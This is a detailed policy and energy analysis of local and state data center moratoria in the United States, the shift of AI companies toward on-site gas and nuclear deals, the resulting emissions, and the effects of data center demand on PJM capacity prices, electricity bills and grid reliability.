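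Generating power on site makes a data center project more dependent on its air permit. Thomas (2026) notes in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* that air permits often go through offices the governor controls. A governor who opposes data centers can therefore block on-site generation, the main alternative to a crowded grid.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI began running its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in the summer of 2024, partly on gas turbines without air permits. The county health department treated the turbines as temporary equipment, which it exempted from permits for up to 364 days. People in nearby neighborhoods, which already had a lot of heavy industry, objected to the exhaust. In the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs. The county granted a permit for 15 turbines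 that July, after Colossus had been running for about a year.

xAI put turbines for its second Memphis site just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where it dealt with a different regulator. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the Memphis City Council voted 7–5 in October 2026 to pause new data centers for 135 days, after an 18-month proposal failed in a 6–6 tie. The pause came more than two years after xAI's Colossus opened.

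### How local opposition spread

The United States had more than 300 local moratoria on data centers by October 2026, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). Local governments passed 173 of them in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025, according to Michael Bommarito, a legal researcher who keeps a public tracker. His April survey, *Moratorium Nation* (2026), counted 222 moratoria in 30 states, but that total included pauses on solar farms, wind farms, batteries and cryptocurrency mining, and only 148 were in force.

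*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that most of these measures are pauses to give officials time to write rules. A few are permanent. Woodford County became the first in Kentucky to ban data centers outright, and 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban.

Complaints vary by place. In Texas, which has serious droughts, people of both parties worried about water, grid stability and pollution from new gas generators. In New York, the environmental group Earthjustice (2026) emphasized electricity bills, which it said a quarter of New Yorkers already couldn't afford. Officials in Boise, Idaho, also cited noise and heat, and those in Memphis mentioned vibration, traffic and lighting. Many people also distrust the companies, which have often required local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, though Amazon and Google have begun to drop these. Davis and Olson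 describe the opposition to data centers as part of a wider backlash against AI.

By the day after the November 2026 midterms, US voters had decided 47 local measures on data centers that year, and 46 of the results favored tighter controls, according to the election tracker Ballotpedia. A week after the election, Boise adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers", although it had no applications for any. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes such preventive rules as a new phase, since earlier fights usually began with a particular project.

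The number of canceled projects is much less certain. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) gives an estimate of $64 billion in blocked or delayed projects, but that figure was already circulating in early 2025, before most of the moratoria. It is also small by current standards, since Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which local opponents have helped to delay, would alone cost $165 billion.

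Some developers have gone to court, and Bommarito noted in April that litigation was ongoing in several jurisdictions. A moratorium generally has to apply without discrimination and serve a valid public purpose, such as protecting health or infrastructure, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*. State law often adds rules about procedure and length. It is difficult to argue that a pause takes property without compensation, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A developer probably has a better chance if a city skipped a required hearing or exceeded its powers, but even then the lawsuit can easily last longer than a six-month pause.

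### When states join in

State pauses matter more than local ones because a developer can't avoid them by moving to the next county. New York imposed the first in July 2026. The legislature had passed a one-year moratorium for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, but Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower order. According to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), the order suspends discretionary state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. Applications that were complete before the order can proceed, as can projects that need only routine registrations. The order doesn't affect local permits.

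Governor Hochul's announcement, published by WebWire as *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, described a pause of up to one year, but under the order the pause lasts until the state finishes an environmental study. Hochul also plans to seek repeal of the sales tax exemptions for very large data centers. The order has delayed nearly 1 gigawatt of data center capacity, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate that Davis and Olson cite, although developers had asked to connect almost 12 gigawatts to the state's grid.

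Oregon suspended air and water-discharge permits for data centers until July 2027. Pennsylvania now requires the local government's consent before it will issue state permits, so a town's refusal also blocks those permits.

Texas changed course fastest. In November 2025, Governor Greg Abbott wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development". By June 2026, he was telling regulators to make data centers pay for the grid equipment they need (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). On August 3, Abbott paused new grid connections for data centers until ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, had audited every project in its queue. On September 21, he extended the pause to environmental permits, so developers couldn't avoid it by building their own gas plants.

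Texas had trouble enforcing its pause. *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen found at least six new stormwater permits that it linked to data centers. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) suspended the permits, then shut down its automatic filing system and made companies apply on paper.

Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a longer moratorium. Ten days later, Abbott's office told the agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts, and the agency resumed issuing permits. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT will present its full findings on December 10. The pause in environmental permits had lasted less than eight weeks, but Hinojosa could impose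 another after taking office in January.

### Federal attempts to speed construction

The federal government has been trying to speed up construction. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to exempt more large data centers from lengthy environmental reviews and to make federal land available for them. The order applies to data centers that would add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites to start with, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Idaho National Laboratory.

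In October 2025, the energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, to write national rules for connecting users of more than 20 megawatts to the grid. In December, FERC ordered the grid operator PJM to set clear terms for data centers located beside power plants.

These measures can shorten federal reviews and the wait for a grid connection, but they don't let federal officials overrule a county's zoning decision on private land. A developer on federal land may be exempt from local zoning, but any gas plant it builds would normally still need a state air permit. Congress could try to override state and local restrictions, but campaigners want it to add federal ones. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* proposes a national pause that would leave states free to set stricter rules.

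### How much construction the pauses delay

The best estimates come from SemiAnalysis, which checks each project against local restrictions. In September 2026, it found about 20 gigawatts of planned capacity in areas with local restrictions and expected only 1.5 gigawatts to be late. By October, the estimate of late capacity had risen to 2.3 gigawatts out of 21, in three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most of the other projects were already protected from the new rules or wouldn't need the suspended approval until after the local pause ended. Both estimates exclude the Texas permit pause.

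SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 38 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. Even if all 2.3 gigawatts had been due to open that year, losing them would reduce the new capacity by 6%. If AI's power supply doubles each year, that loss would delay its growth by less than three weeks.

The risk is larger for 2028. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) forecasts 62 gigawatts of new US capacity that year, most of it not yet under construction and almost 30% of it in Texas. It estimated before the election that a Texas freeze would last close to a year if it ran until new laws took effect. The restart in November gives some projects time to get their permits before Hinojosa takes office.

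Barkin and colleagues also calculated that about 30 gigawatts of the 2028 capacity would be in states with pro-pause governors if such candidates won all their races. If all 30 gigawatts opened a year late, US capacity at the end of 2028 would be about 24% below plan, or five months behind schedule. World capacity would be a little over three months behind if the United States kept its 72% share of AI computing and other countries built on schedule. If the United States opened no new AI data centers for a year, world capacity would be about eight months behind.

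These are high estimates, because governors may compromise and developers can install the chips elsewhere. Thomas counts nine states where the governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause, and these states have 41% of planned US capacity. But the planned capacity includes many speculative projects that developers will never build, and the pledges cover new construction, not the 57 gigawatts already under way.

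### Whether developers can go elsewhere

*The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues that a refused data center "simply goes elsewhere" because the demand for computing remains. The argument is based on incentives rather than a count of projects that moved, but xAI's use of Mississippi is consistent with it. A developer can easily move chips and generators but not land, a gas pipeline or a place in the grid queue, so starting again can delay a project by a year or more. Large companies reduce this risk by preparing several sites at once.

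Moving abroad is harder, because the new country needs spare power and the US government has to allow the export of advanced chips. Some other countries also restrict data centers (Korolov, 2026, *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*). But restrictions would stop relocation only if nearly all the places with enough power and land refused data centers at about the same time.

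A growing number of moratoria is weak evidence that local opposition is slowing data center construction, because a ban delays nothing in a town where no one has applied to build. A continued rise in the delayed share of capacity in restricted areas would be stronger evidence. On SemiAnalysis's figures, that share rose from about 8% in September to 11% in October, a difference of less than a gigawatt. Repeated extensions of moratoria would also be stronger evidence, and Edmond, Oklahoma, has already extended its pause to June 2027. The clearest sign would be a fall in total capacity under construction nationwide while companies still had the chips, money and power to build.

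A local moratorium stops data center construction in one area, whereas an AI pause would restrict the training of powerful models wherever it took place. A county that blocks a project over noise or water doesn't limit what developers can train on the chips they already have, and it may approve the same building once the company changes the cooling system or pays for a substation. Still, the blog Debate Arguments notes that some people who want to slow AI for safety reasons see construction moratoria as a way to do it.

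## What a shortage of electricity does to clean energy and emissions

AI companies that can't get enough power from the grid are buying gas engines and turbines to use now, and signing deals for nuclear reactors that haven't been built yet. Until about 2030, the gas will affect emissions more than the reactors will, so each unit of electricity that AI uses will cause more emissions than it would if the grid could meet demand. But a shortage also limits how much electricity data centers can use, so it probably lowers their total emissions in the meantime.

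### Gas lock-in or cheaper clean power

Critics of the data center boom expect the shortage to do lasting harm. A company in a hurry buys whatever generators it can get, which mostly burn gas and can run for decades. Utilities that need more power for data centers keep old coal plants open. When an AI company buys the output of an existing nuclear plant, other customers have to replace that power, often with gas or coal.

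The opposite view is that AI companies are the customers that new clean technologies have lacked. Wind and solar are cheap but depend on the weather. Nuclear reactors and geothermal plants, which use heat from underground, can run at any hour. But the first plants of a new design cost far more than later ones, and few buyers will pay the difference. AI companies can afford to, because electricity is only a few percent of the cost of their computing. If they pay for the first plants, later ones may become cheap enough for ordinary utilities.

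The most complete figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Its latest report on the subject, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), estimates that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Consumption at AI-focused data centers grew 50%. The report projects that the total will reach about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity.

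In that projection, renewable generation for data centers grows by more than 200 terawatt-hours between 2025 and 2030, to 360. Gas generation more than doubles, to about 340, and nuclear rises from 75 to nearly 120. Coal still supplies about a fifth of the total, mainly in China.

The IEA now expects gas generation for data centers to grow faster than it previously forecast. Its *Energy and AI* (2025) projected growth of 175 terawatt-hours by 2035, and Spencer and Singh now expect about that much by 2030. Both reports project that data centers will consume 1,193 terawatt-hours in 2035, but projected emissions for that year rose from 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to about 350 million. One revision is weak evidence of a trend, but this is the change that people worried about lock-in would predict.

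### Orders, conditional deals and working plants

The totals in headlines about gas and nuclear power often combine plants that are running, plants that are funded and plants that may never be built.

| Power source for data centers | In use | Firm contracts or orders | Conditional deals and plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site gas, including fuel cells | Enough for about 3 GW of US computing equipment by the end of 2026 | 75 GW of equipment | Over 100 GW planned, overlapping with the orders |
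| Existing nuclear plants | Most already supply the grid | 7.1 GW | – |
| Small modular reactors | None | None with firm financing | 45 GW |

The figures for gas in use and on order come from Holbrook and colleagues, and the rest from Spencer and Singh. Some companies that had avoided on-site gas are now buying it. Google, long the most reluctant of the large technology companies, is installing 930 megawatts of off-grid turbines at a site in Texas, and Microsoft signed up for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site power in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

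Spencer and Singh nevertheless project only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas by 2030. They checked satellite images of 63 planned power plants totaling 50 gigawatts and found that construction had not started on 75% of that capacity in February 2026. Counts of planned plants also vary a lot. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), an IEA presentation from June, put planned US capacity at 47 gigawatts, about half the agency's count two months earlier.

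The IEA's projection is probably too low, because buyers ordered about 20 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026 alone, after the agency had finished its count. But some projects fail before their plants are running, and their turbines end up on a growing secondary market. An estimate of 50 gigawatts by 2030 looks plausible but high.

Small modular reactors are designed to be built in parts in factories, and usually have an output of 300 megawatts or less. Deals to buy their power grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts about a year later. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes these deals as conditional, so the AI company will buy the power only if the developer meets certain terms. One announcement, from the start-up Deep Fission, covers 12.5 gigawatts for data centers and other large users. Spencer and Singh expect the first commercial small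 modular reactors around 2030, so these reactors can contribute very little before then.

Deals with existing nuclear plants are much firmer, but they don't all add clean power. Microsoft's contract for 835 megawatts is funding the restart of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, planned for 2027. Amazon's contract, for up to 1,920 megawatts, is with Pennsylvania's Susquehanna plant, which was already running. It may help keep the plant open longer, but until the plant would otherwise have closed, the contract mostly changes who gets the electricity.

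### What 50 gigawatts of gas would emit

Suppose on-site gas plants reach 50 gigawatts and run at 80% of capacity on average:

50 gigawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.8 = 350 terawatt-hours a year

350 terawatt-hours × 0.43 million tonnes of CO2 per terawatt-hour = 150 million tonnes a year

The emissions depend on how much of the fuel's energy the plants turn into electricity. The figure of 0.43 is based on an efficiency of 47%, which is reasonable for a mix of piston engines, turbines and fuel cells. Combined-cycle plants, the most efficient gas plants, use the heat of a turbine's exhaust to drive a second turbine.

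| Type of plant | Efficiency | CO2 from 350 terawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle plant on the grid | 57% | 124 million tonnes |
| Mix of on-site equipment | 47% | 150 million tonnes |
| Single turbines | 40% | 177 million tonnes |

The shortage is responsible for only about 26 million of the 150 million tonnes if a better grid would have powered the same data centers from new combined-cycle plants, but for nearly all of them if it would have used wind, solar and batteries. Holbrook and colleagues argue that AI companies would gladly accept 30% lower efficiency to get power sooner, which would mean burning about 43% more gas for the same electricity.

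The United States emits about 4.8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year from energy, so 150 million tonnes would be about 3% of the national total. It would be 0.4% of the roughly 35 billion tonnes the world emits by burning fuel, and close to the 180 million tonnes emitted in 2024 to generate electricity for the world's data centers.

The 80% figure is on the high side for plants without a grid connection. Spencer and Singh estimate that such a plant needs spare capacity equal to 30% to 70% of the data center's demand. With that much spare capacity, 50 gigawatts of generators could supply a steady load of only 29 to 38 gigawatts, and emissions would be 110 million to 145 million tonnes.

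Leaks add to the total, because natural gas is mostly methane, which warms the climate far more than the same weight of CO2. Burning a tonne of methane produces 2.75 tonnes of CO2, so the plants in the example would burn about 55 million tonnes of gas a year. If another 1% of that amount leaked from wells and pipelines, it would cause as much warming over a century as 16 million tonnes of CO2. Over 20 years the figure would be 45 million tonnes, because methane causes most of its warming early. Estimates for the US gas system mostly range from 1% to 3%, and at 3% the leaks would cause nearly as much warming over 20 years as the plants' CO2. Piston engines, the equipment data centers now order most, also release some gas unburned.

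### Why a temporary gas plant may keep running

Developers often describe on-site gas as temporary power until the grid connection arrives, and some have kept to that plan. xAI ran more than 400 megawatts of turbines at its first Memphis site, then scaled them back once it had a 150-megawatt grid connection. If all 50 gigawatts of gas power in the example became backup and ran 5% of the time, emissions from it would fall from 150 million tonnes a year to about 9 million.

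Once a company has paid for its own gas generators, it can save money by running them even after its grid connection is ready. Spencer and Singh find that on-site power costs more than grid power in much of the United States, but most of the extra cost comes from buying the plant. At their assumed gas price of $4 per million British thermal units and 40% efficiency, the fuel for a megawatt-hour costs only about $34, while large industrial users pay at least $60 for grid power in states such as Texas. Lenders also want long contracts before they finance a plant, and a data center that has promised to pay for the power for many years has little reason to stop using it.

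AI is only one cause of the rush to build gas plants. Buyers outside the United States placed nearly 60% of the world's turbine orders in 2025, and data centers were rarely the reason. US buyers ordered 54 gigawatts, about 10% of it to power data centers directly. Utilities ordered another 24 gigawatts in states that have many data centers or are adding them quickly, partly to supply those data centers.

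While turbine factories are full, a data center's order may take a turbine that another buyer would have used, instead of adding to the number of gas plants built. The effect on emissions then depends on what the other buyer does. If a utility had wanted the turbine to replace a coal plant and now has to keep the coal plant open, emissions rise by more than the amount from the data center's own gas use.

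### Coal plants that stay open

Some coal plants are already staying open longer than planned. In 2025, regulators let Georgia Power delay closing several coal units, and the company attributed most of its expected growth in demand to data centers. Just before the J. H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close that year, the US Department of Energy ordered it to keep running, and then renewed the order. The department cited a regional shortage of power, but the Trump administration also supports coal for other reasons, so data centers don't account for the whole delay.

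A gigawatt of coal capacity running half the time emits about 4.4 million tonnes of CO2 a year. About 34 gigawatts of such plants, a fifth of the US coal fleet, would emit as much as the 50 gigawatts of gas in the example while producing less than half as much electricity. If delayed closures became common, they could affect the climate more than on-site gas, though most of the plants would have emitted the same amount per year before the AI boom.

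### Contracts and reported emissions

Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. Data center companies' new contracts that year covered more than 40 terawatt-hours of electricity annually. Spencer and Singh expect these companies' contracts to equal half of commercial data centers' consumption by 2027, up from less than 20% in 2021. The contracts support clean energy by helping developers borrow money to build wind and solar farms.

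A company can match its annual electricity use in Virginia by buying solar power in Texas, even though some of that use is at night, when the Virginia grid relies heavily on gas. Annual contracts for clean power equal to half of data centers' use therefore don't mean that half of their electricity is clean. Google and Microsoft have set targets to match their use with clean power in every hour by 2030. The IEA found that a mix of wind, solar and batteries can meet 80% of demand hour by hour at roughly the price of ordinary annual contracts, but covering nearly all of it costs more.

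Companies' emissions reports usually give them credit for contracts to buy clean power. Google reported that emissions from its data centers' electricity fell 12% in 2024, even though the centers used 27% more electricity. Its total emissions were still about 50% higher than in 2019, largely because of suppliers and construction. Microsoft's total emissions were about 23% higher than in 2020. In these reports, the contracts have offset much of the growth in electricity use, but the figures are a poor measure of what power plants near the data centers burned.

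Demand for batteries rises however data centers get their power. Spencer and Singh expect battery capacity at data centers, excluding batteries that only cover brief outages, to grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 20 to 25 gigawatts in 2030. On-site gas plants need batteries to smooth the swings in demand from AI chips. One data center operator has signed a contract for a battery that will store four times as much energy as the previous largest project, which could help lower the cost of storing power for days instead of hours.

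### How the shortage holds down demand

The five largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend 75% more in 2026. Despite this, the IEA's central forecast of electricity use in 2030 hardly changed, and its highest forecast fell by a fifth.

| IEA scenario for data centers in 2030 | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off: AI spreads faster and bottlenecks ease | 1,264 TWh | 1,008 TWh |
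| Base: the central forecast | 946 TWh | 945 TWh |
| High Efficiency: chips and models need less power | 792 TWh | 868 TWh |
| Headwinds: AI spreads slowly and bottlenecks persist | 669 TWh | 833 TWh |

The low forecasts rose because companies are investing heavily, while the high forecast fell because shortages of grid connections, turbines, transformers and memory chips limit how fast those companies can get data centers running. Analysts cited by Spencer and Singh estimate that the supply of high-bandwidth memory allows at most 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027.

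A power shortage pushes companies toward gas, which raises emissions per unit of electricity, but it also reduces the amount of electricity used. People who warn about gas lock-in often leave out this second effect. Data centers use 25% less electricity in the current central forecast than in the old Lift-Off scenario, so each unit would have to cause a third more CO2 for total emissions to be equal. The IEA's 2025 projections imply about 0.34 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour in 2030. Even if every data center ran entirely on the on-site gas in the example, that figure would rise by only about a quarter, to 0.43.

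The Lift-Off scenario also assumes stronger demand for AI, and shortages of memory chips and power both hold back data centers. If electricity accounts for only half of the difference, on-site gas would still have to supply nearly two thirds of all data center power to cancel the benefit. Spencer and Singh expect on-site gas to cover 6% to 13% of the growth in US data center capacity. The shortage could still raise total emissions if it kept many coal plants running. Some of the reduction is also only temporary, because companies will use the electricity once they can get it.

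The IEA's forecasts may all be too low. The IEA assumes that the number of AI chips shipped each year will grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, but at the recent growth rate of about 1.6-fold a year, that would take less than two years. If the world instead adds 50 gigawatts of power for AI every year after 2026, AI would have about 260 gigawatts in 2030. At the average use implied by the 2025 figures, it would consume about 1,300 terawatt-hours, nearly three times the 465 that the IEA expects for AI-focused data centers. At 0.34 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, that would emit about 440 million tonnes, or 1.3% of the world's emissions from burning fuel. This is a serious addition when most countries are trying to cut emissions, though less than many people fear.

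### What AI could save

AI can also reduce emissions by helping factories, buildings and vehicles use less energy. The IEA estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could save 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2035, about 4% of the energy sector's emissions. A quarter of that saving would offset data centers' emissions that year, according to the latest projection.

Adoption is too slow to count on even those savings, and the IEA found no existing momentum that would produce them. Energy companies it surveyed named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle. Many buildings lack the sensors and controls that the software needs, and only 43% of the world's electricity meters are digitally connected. Many regulated utilities earn a return on the equipment they buy, so they profit more from building a new power line than from software that lets an existing one carry more.

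Lower costs can also lead people to use more energy. Self-driving cars could use over 20% less fuel per kilometer but draw passengers away from trains and buses. If AI helped oil companies cut the price of crude by $10 a barrel, burning the extra fuel would emit as much CO2 as 20 million cars. Spencer and Singh estimate that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. They think AI could also save 3%, so the added demand could offset anywhere from about a third of the savings to more than all of them. These estimates assume fairly ordinary economic growth, so they don't cover transformative AI.

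Most of the savings don't depend on giant data centers. The software that controls a building's heating or forecasts a wind farm's output often uses older methods or small models that need little computing power. A shortage of electricity for large AI models would do little to delay these savings, and AI companies therefore can't fairly count all of them as a benefit of building more data centers.

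### Before and after 2030

Through 2030, a power shortage will probably push AI companies toward gas. They have firm orders for 75 gigawatts of on-site equipment, while small reactors have no firm financing and will barely have started operating by then. Geothermal power may arrive sooner, with the first new-generation commercial plant due in 2026 or 2027, but Google's and Meta's contracts with geothermal companies each cover at most 150 megawatts. Renewables are still likely to grow more than gas worldwide, mainly because they are cheap and quick to build, as they were before the shortage.

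In the 2030s, small reactors could generate about 355 terawatt-hours a year, almost exactly as much as the gas plants in the example, if developers built all 45 gigawatts and ran them 90% of the time. More important, the experience of building them could make later reactors cheaper for countries and industries not involved in AI. Geothermal power and long-lasting batteries could also get cheaper this way, and they can improve faster because they take less time to build.

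That outcome depends on AI companies turning conditional deals into firm ones soon. A reactor probably needs financing and a construction license by about 2030 to run by 2035, and the companies will have to commit while cheaper gas plants are already running. If they don't, the generators they bought to get through the shortage could still supply much of their power in the 2040s.

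## What competition for grid capacity does to bills, reliability and other construction

A new data center can raise or lower other people's electricity bills, depending on whether the grid has spare capacity. Much of the US grid had spare capacity until about 2024, and growing demand probably held average rates down. Since then, a shortage of power plants in PJM, whose grid serves 67 million people, has added roughly $20 a month to the cost of supplying a typical household, and data centers account for a large part of that. There is much less evidence that data centers have delayed new homes and factories.

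### How one large customer changes everyone's bill

Utilities spend much of their money on power plants and lines that cost about the same however much electricity they sell. Suppose that each year a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion and sells 10 terawatt-hours. A data center with a steady load of about 230 megawatts then needs another 2 terawatt-hours a year.

| What happens | Fixed costs per year | Sales | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour |
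|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1.0 billion | 10 TWh | 10.0 cents |
| It opens, and the grid has room | $1.0 billion | 12 TWh | 8.3 cents |
| It opens, and the utility has to build for it | $1.3 billion | 12 TWh | 10.8 cents |
| The utility builds, but it never opens | $1.3 billion | 10 TWh | 13.0 cents |

In this example, the other customers gain if the new equipment costs less than $200 million a year, and lose if it costs more.

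In its capacity auctions, PJM pays nearly all power plants the price of the most expensive one it needs. When supply is short, a small increase in demand can therefore raise the price of all the capacity customers were already buying.

### PJM's capacity prices

PJM's price rose more than ninefold in a single auction and has stayed high since:

| Year of supply, from June | Price per megawatt per day | Total | Cost per household per month |
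|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | $2 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $21 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $25 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $25 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $25 |

The last column assumes that a household needs 2.5 kilowatts of capacity when supply is tightest. For 2028/29:

2.5 kilowatts × $0.325 per kilowatt per day × 30.4 days ≈ $25 a month

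PJM (2026) notes that customers whose suppliers own plants or have long-term contracts don't pay the auction price on that capacity. For others, the increase since 2024/25 is about $23 a month. The increase would be larger without the price cap that set the price in the last three auctions. New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement* reports that the 2028/29 price would have been $554.72 without the cap, or about $42 a month for the same household.

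PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the latest auction's cost to data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over the last four auctions, the total is $29.4 billion, or 46%. The $6.3 billion implies at most about $9 a month for the household in the example. The true figure is somewhat lower because data centers pay for their own capacity. Some of the cost comes from data centers that don't exist yet, since PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts.

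Capacity is only part of the cost of electricity. Howland (2026) reported in August, in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, that PJM's total wholesale costs had risen 46% so far that year, to $56.7 billion. Even if data centers' 9% share of those costs were entirely new, it would explain only a little over a quarter of the increase.

SemiAnalysis puts more of the blame on PJM. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that errors in PJM's model of supply and demand cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. This is compatible with the market monitor's figures, because in a tight market a forecasting error and a group of new data centers can each raise the price a lot. The error would probably have cost less if demand had not been growing.

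High prices are meant to attract new power plants but have so far attracted few. New plants and upgrades made up only 525 of the 138,318 megawatts that PJM bought for 2028/29. One reason is that each auction guarantees a price for only one year, while a gas plant takes several years to build and decades to pay off. PJM has concluded that its current market can't secure enough supply, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). For now, most of the extra money goes to the owners of existing plants, which may lead some of them to keep plants open that they would otherwise close.

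### Why rates could fall in the same country

In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), Watten, Bistline and Blanford found that data centers lowered average US electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. They work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which gets much of its funding from utilities. They estimate that doubling a state's data center capacity reduced residential rates by about 3.5%, and that growth from 2019 to 2024 reduced them by about 6%.

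Comparing power prices in states with more and fewer data centers could mislead, because developers may choose places where power is already cheap. To address this, Watten and colleagues used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Companies later laid fiber-optic cables along those highways, and data centers need fast connections, so states with more planned highway attracted more data centers. The plan should otherwise have little effect on today's power prices except through population and economic activity, which the study takes into account. If the plan affects prices in some other way, the estimate is wrong.

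The EPRI result is consistent with PJM's figures. The study ends in 2024, before PJM's higher prices took effect in June 2025. It also covers whole electricity bills nationwide, and most of a bill pays for things other than capacity. In Virginia, data centers use over 20% of the electricity, yet rates rose less than average. Average prices rose 40% in five years in California, which added few data centers, mainly because of wildfires. Watten and colleagues warn that the benefit could disappear if turbines and transformers are scarce or if utilities build for customers who never arrive, and PJM now faces both risks.

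Data centers can also raise nearby electricity prices by filling up power lines, which forces the grid to use more expensive local plants. A University of Southern California study, summarized in the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers*, found that this congestion added $2.30 per megawatt-hour to the local wholesale price in the year after an area's first data center opened. That would add about $2 to the monthly bill of a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month, if its utility passed on the full amount.

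Goldman Sachs projects that AI construction will raise electricity costs by 6% between 2026 and 2027 and another 3% by 2028 (cited in Fortune, 2026). The two increases would add about $14 to a $150 monthly bill.

### The risk of blackouts

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grids of the United States and Canada. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) found that 13 of 23 areas could run short of power within ten years. It projected that summer peak demand would grow by 224 gigawatts over that period, mostly because of data centers. The previous year's assessment had projected growth of 132 gigawatts.

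In *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, commissioned by four environmental groups, Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) argued that NERC was too pessimistic. NERC counts a power plant only once it has a signed grid connection agreement, but counts a data center at an earlier stage. It also leaves out emergency electricity purchases between regions that have no long-term contract. During a severe winter storm in 2021, the Midwest's grid operator imported over 13 gigawatts. Brooks and colleagues found that planned power plants would fill most of the supply gaps by 2030, even if as many dropped out as in the past.

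But to close every gap, they also had to assume that data centers would need much less power than utilities expect. They cited a 2024 estimate that a lack of chips would limit US data center growth to 65 gigawatts by 2030, while utilities expected 90 gigawatts. Chip sales have grown quickly since then, so this assumption is the weakest part of their case.

NERC's forecasts for 2026 were better than its long-term assessment might suggest. Before the summer, it counted 58 gigawatts of added capacity and flagged four areas at risk, down from six in 2025, according to Utility Dive (2026). The connection delays that frustrate AI companies also give other customers some protection. Bloomberg Government's *Slow Data Center Hookups Offer US Power Grids Summer Relief* (2026) reported that several grid operators had cut their demand forecasts because data centers were connecting more slowly than expected.

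NERC expects demand to rise this winter in 21 of the 23 areas but rates none of them at high risk, according to *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026). Quebec, Canada's Maritime provinces and parts of the US Southeast are at elevated risk. The biggest worry is extreme cold, which raises demand for heating and can cut off gas supplies to power plants.

Data centers can also destabilize a grid that has plenty of power. When the voltage dips, their equipment may switch to batteries within a fraction of a second, leaving the grid with more electricity than it can use. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to disconnect almost at once, removing 1,500 megawatts of demand. Operators had to reduce generation quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far. NERC (2026) has linked large data centers to similar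 disturbances in Texas. Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability* reports that NERC has since issued its highest level of alert, which requires grid companies to act. Improving the settings on data centers' equipment can solve much of this problem and costs far less than building new power plants.

### Who else is waiting

A gigawatt could cover the peak demand of about 400,000 homes at 2.5 kilowatts each. If a utility gives out capacity in the order customers apply, one data center can therefore use up the capacity a growing town would have needed for years. Showing how often this happens is much harder.

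| Who is waiting | What they need | Evidence that data centers have delayed them |
|---|---|---|
| Housing developers | Local grid capacity | A documented case in west London, mostly anecdotes elsewhere |
| Factories | Grid connections, electricians | Mostly anecdotes |
| Utilities | Gas turbines, large transformers | Longer waits and higher prices, partly due to data centers |
| Solar and wind farms | Grid connections, large transformers | Long delays, but no good estimate of data centers' share |
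| Drivers and homeowners adding chargers or heat pumps | Small neighborhood transformers | Little, and the shortage began before the AI boom |

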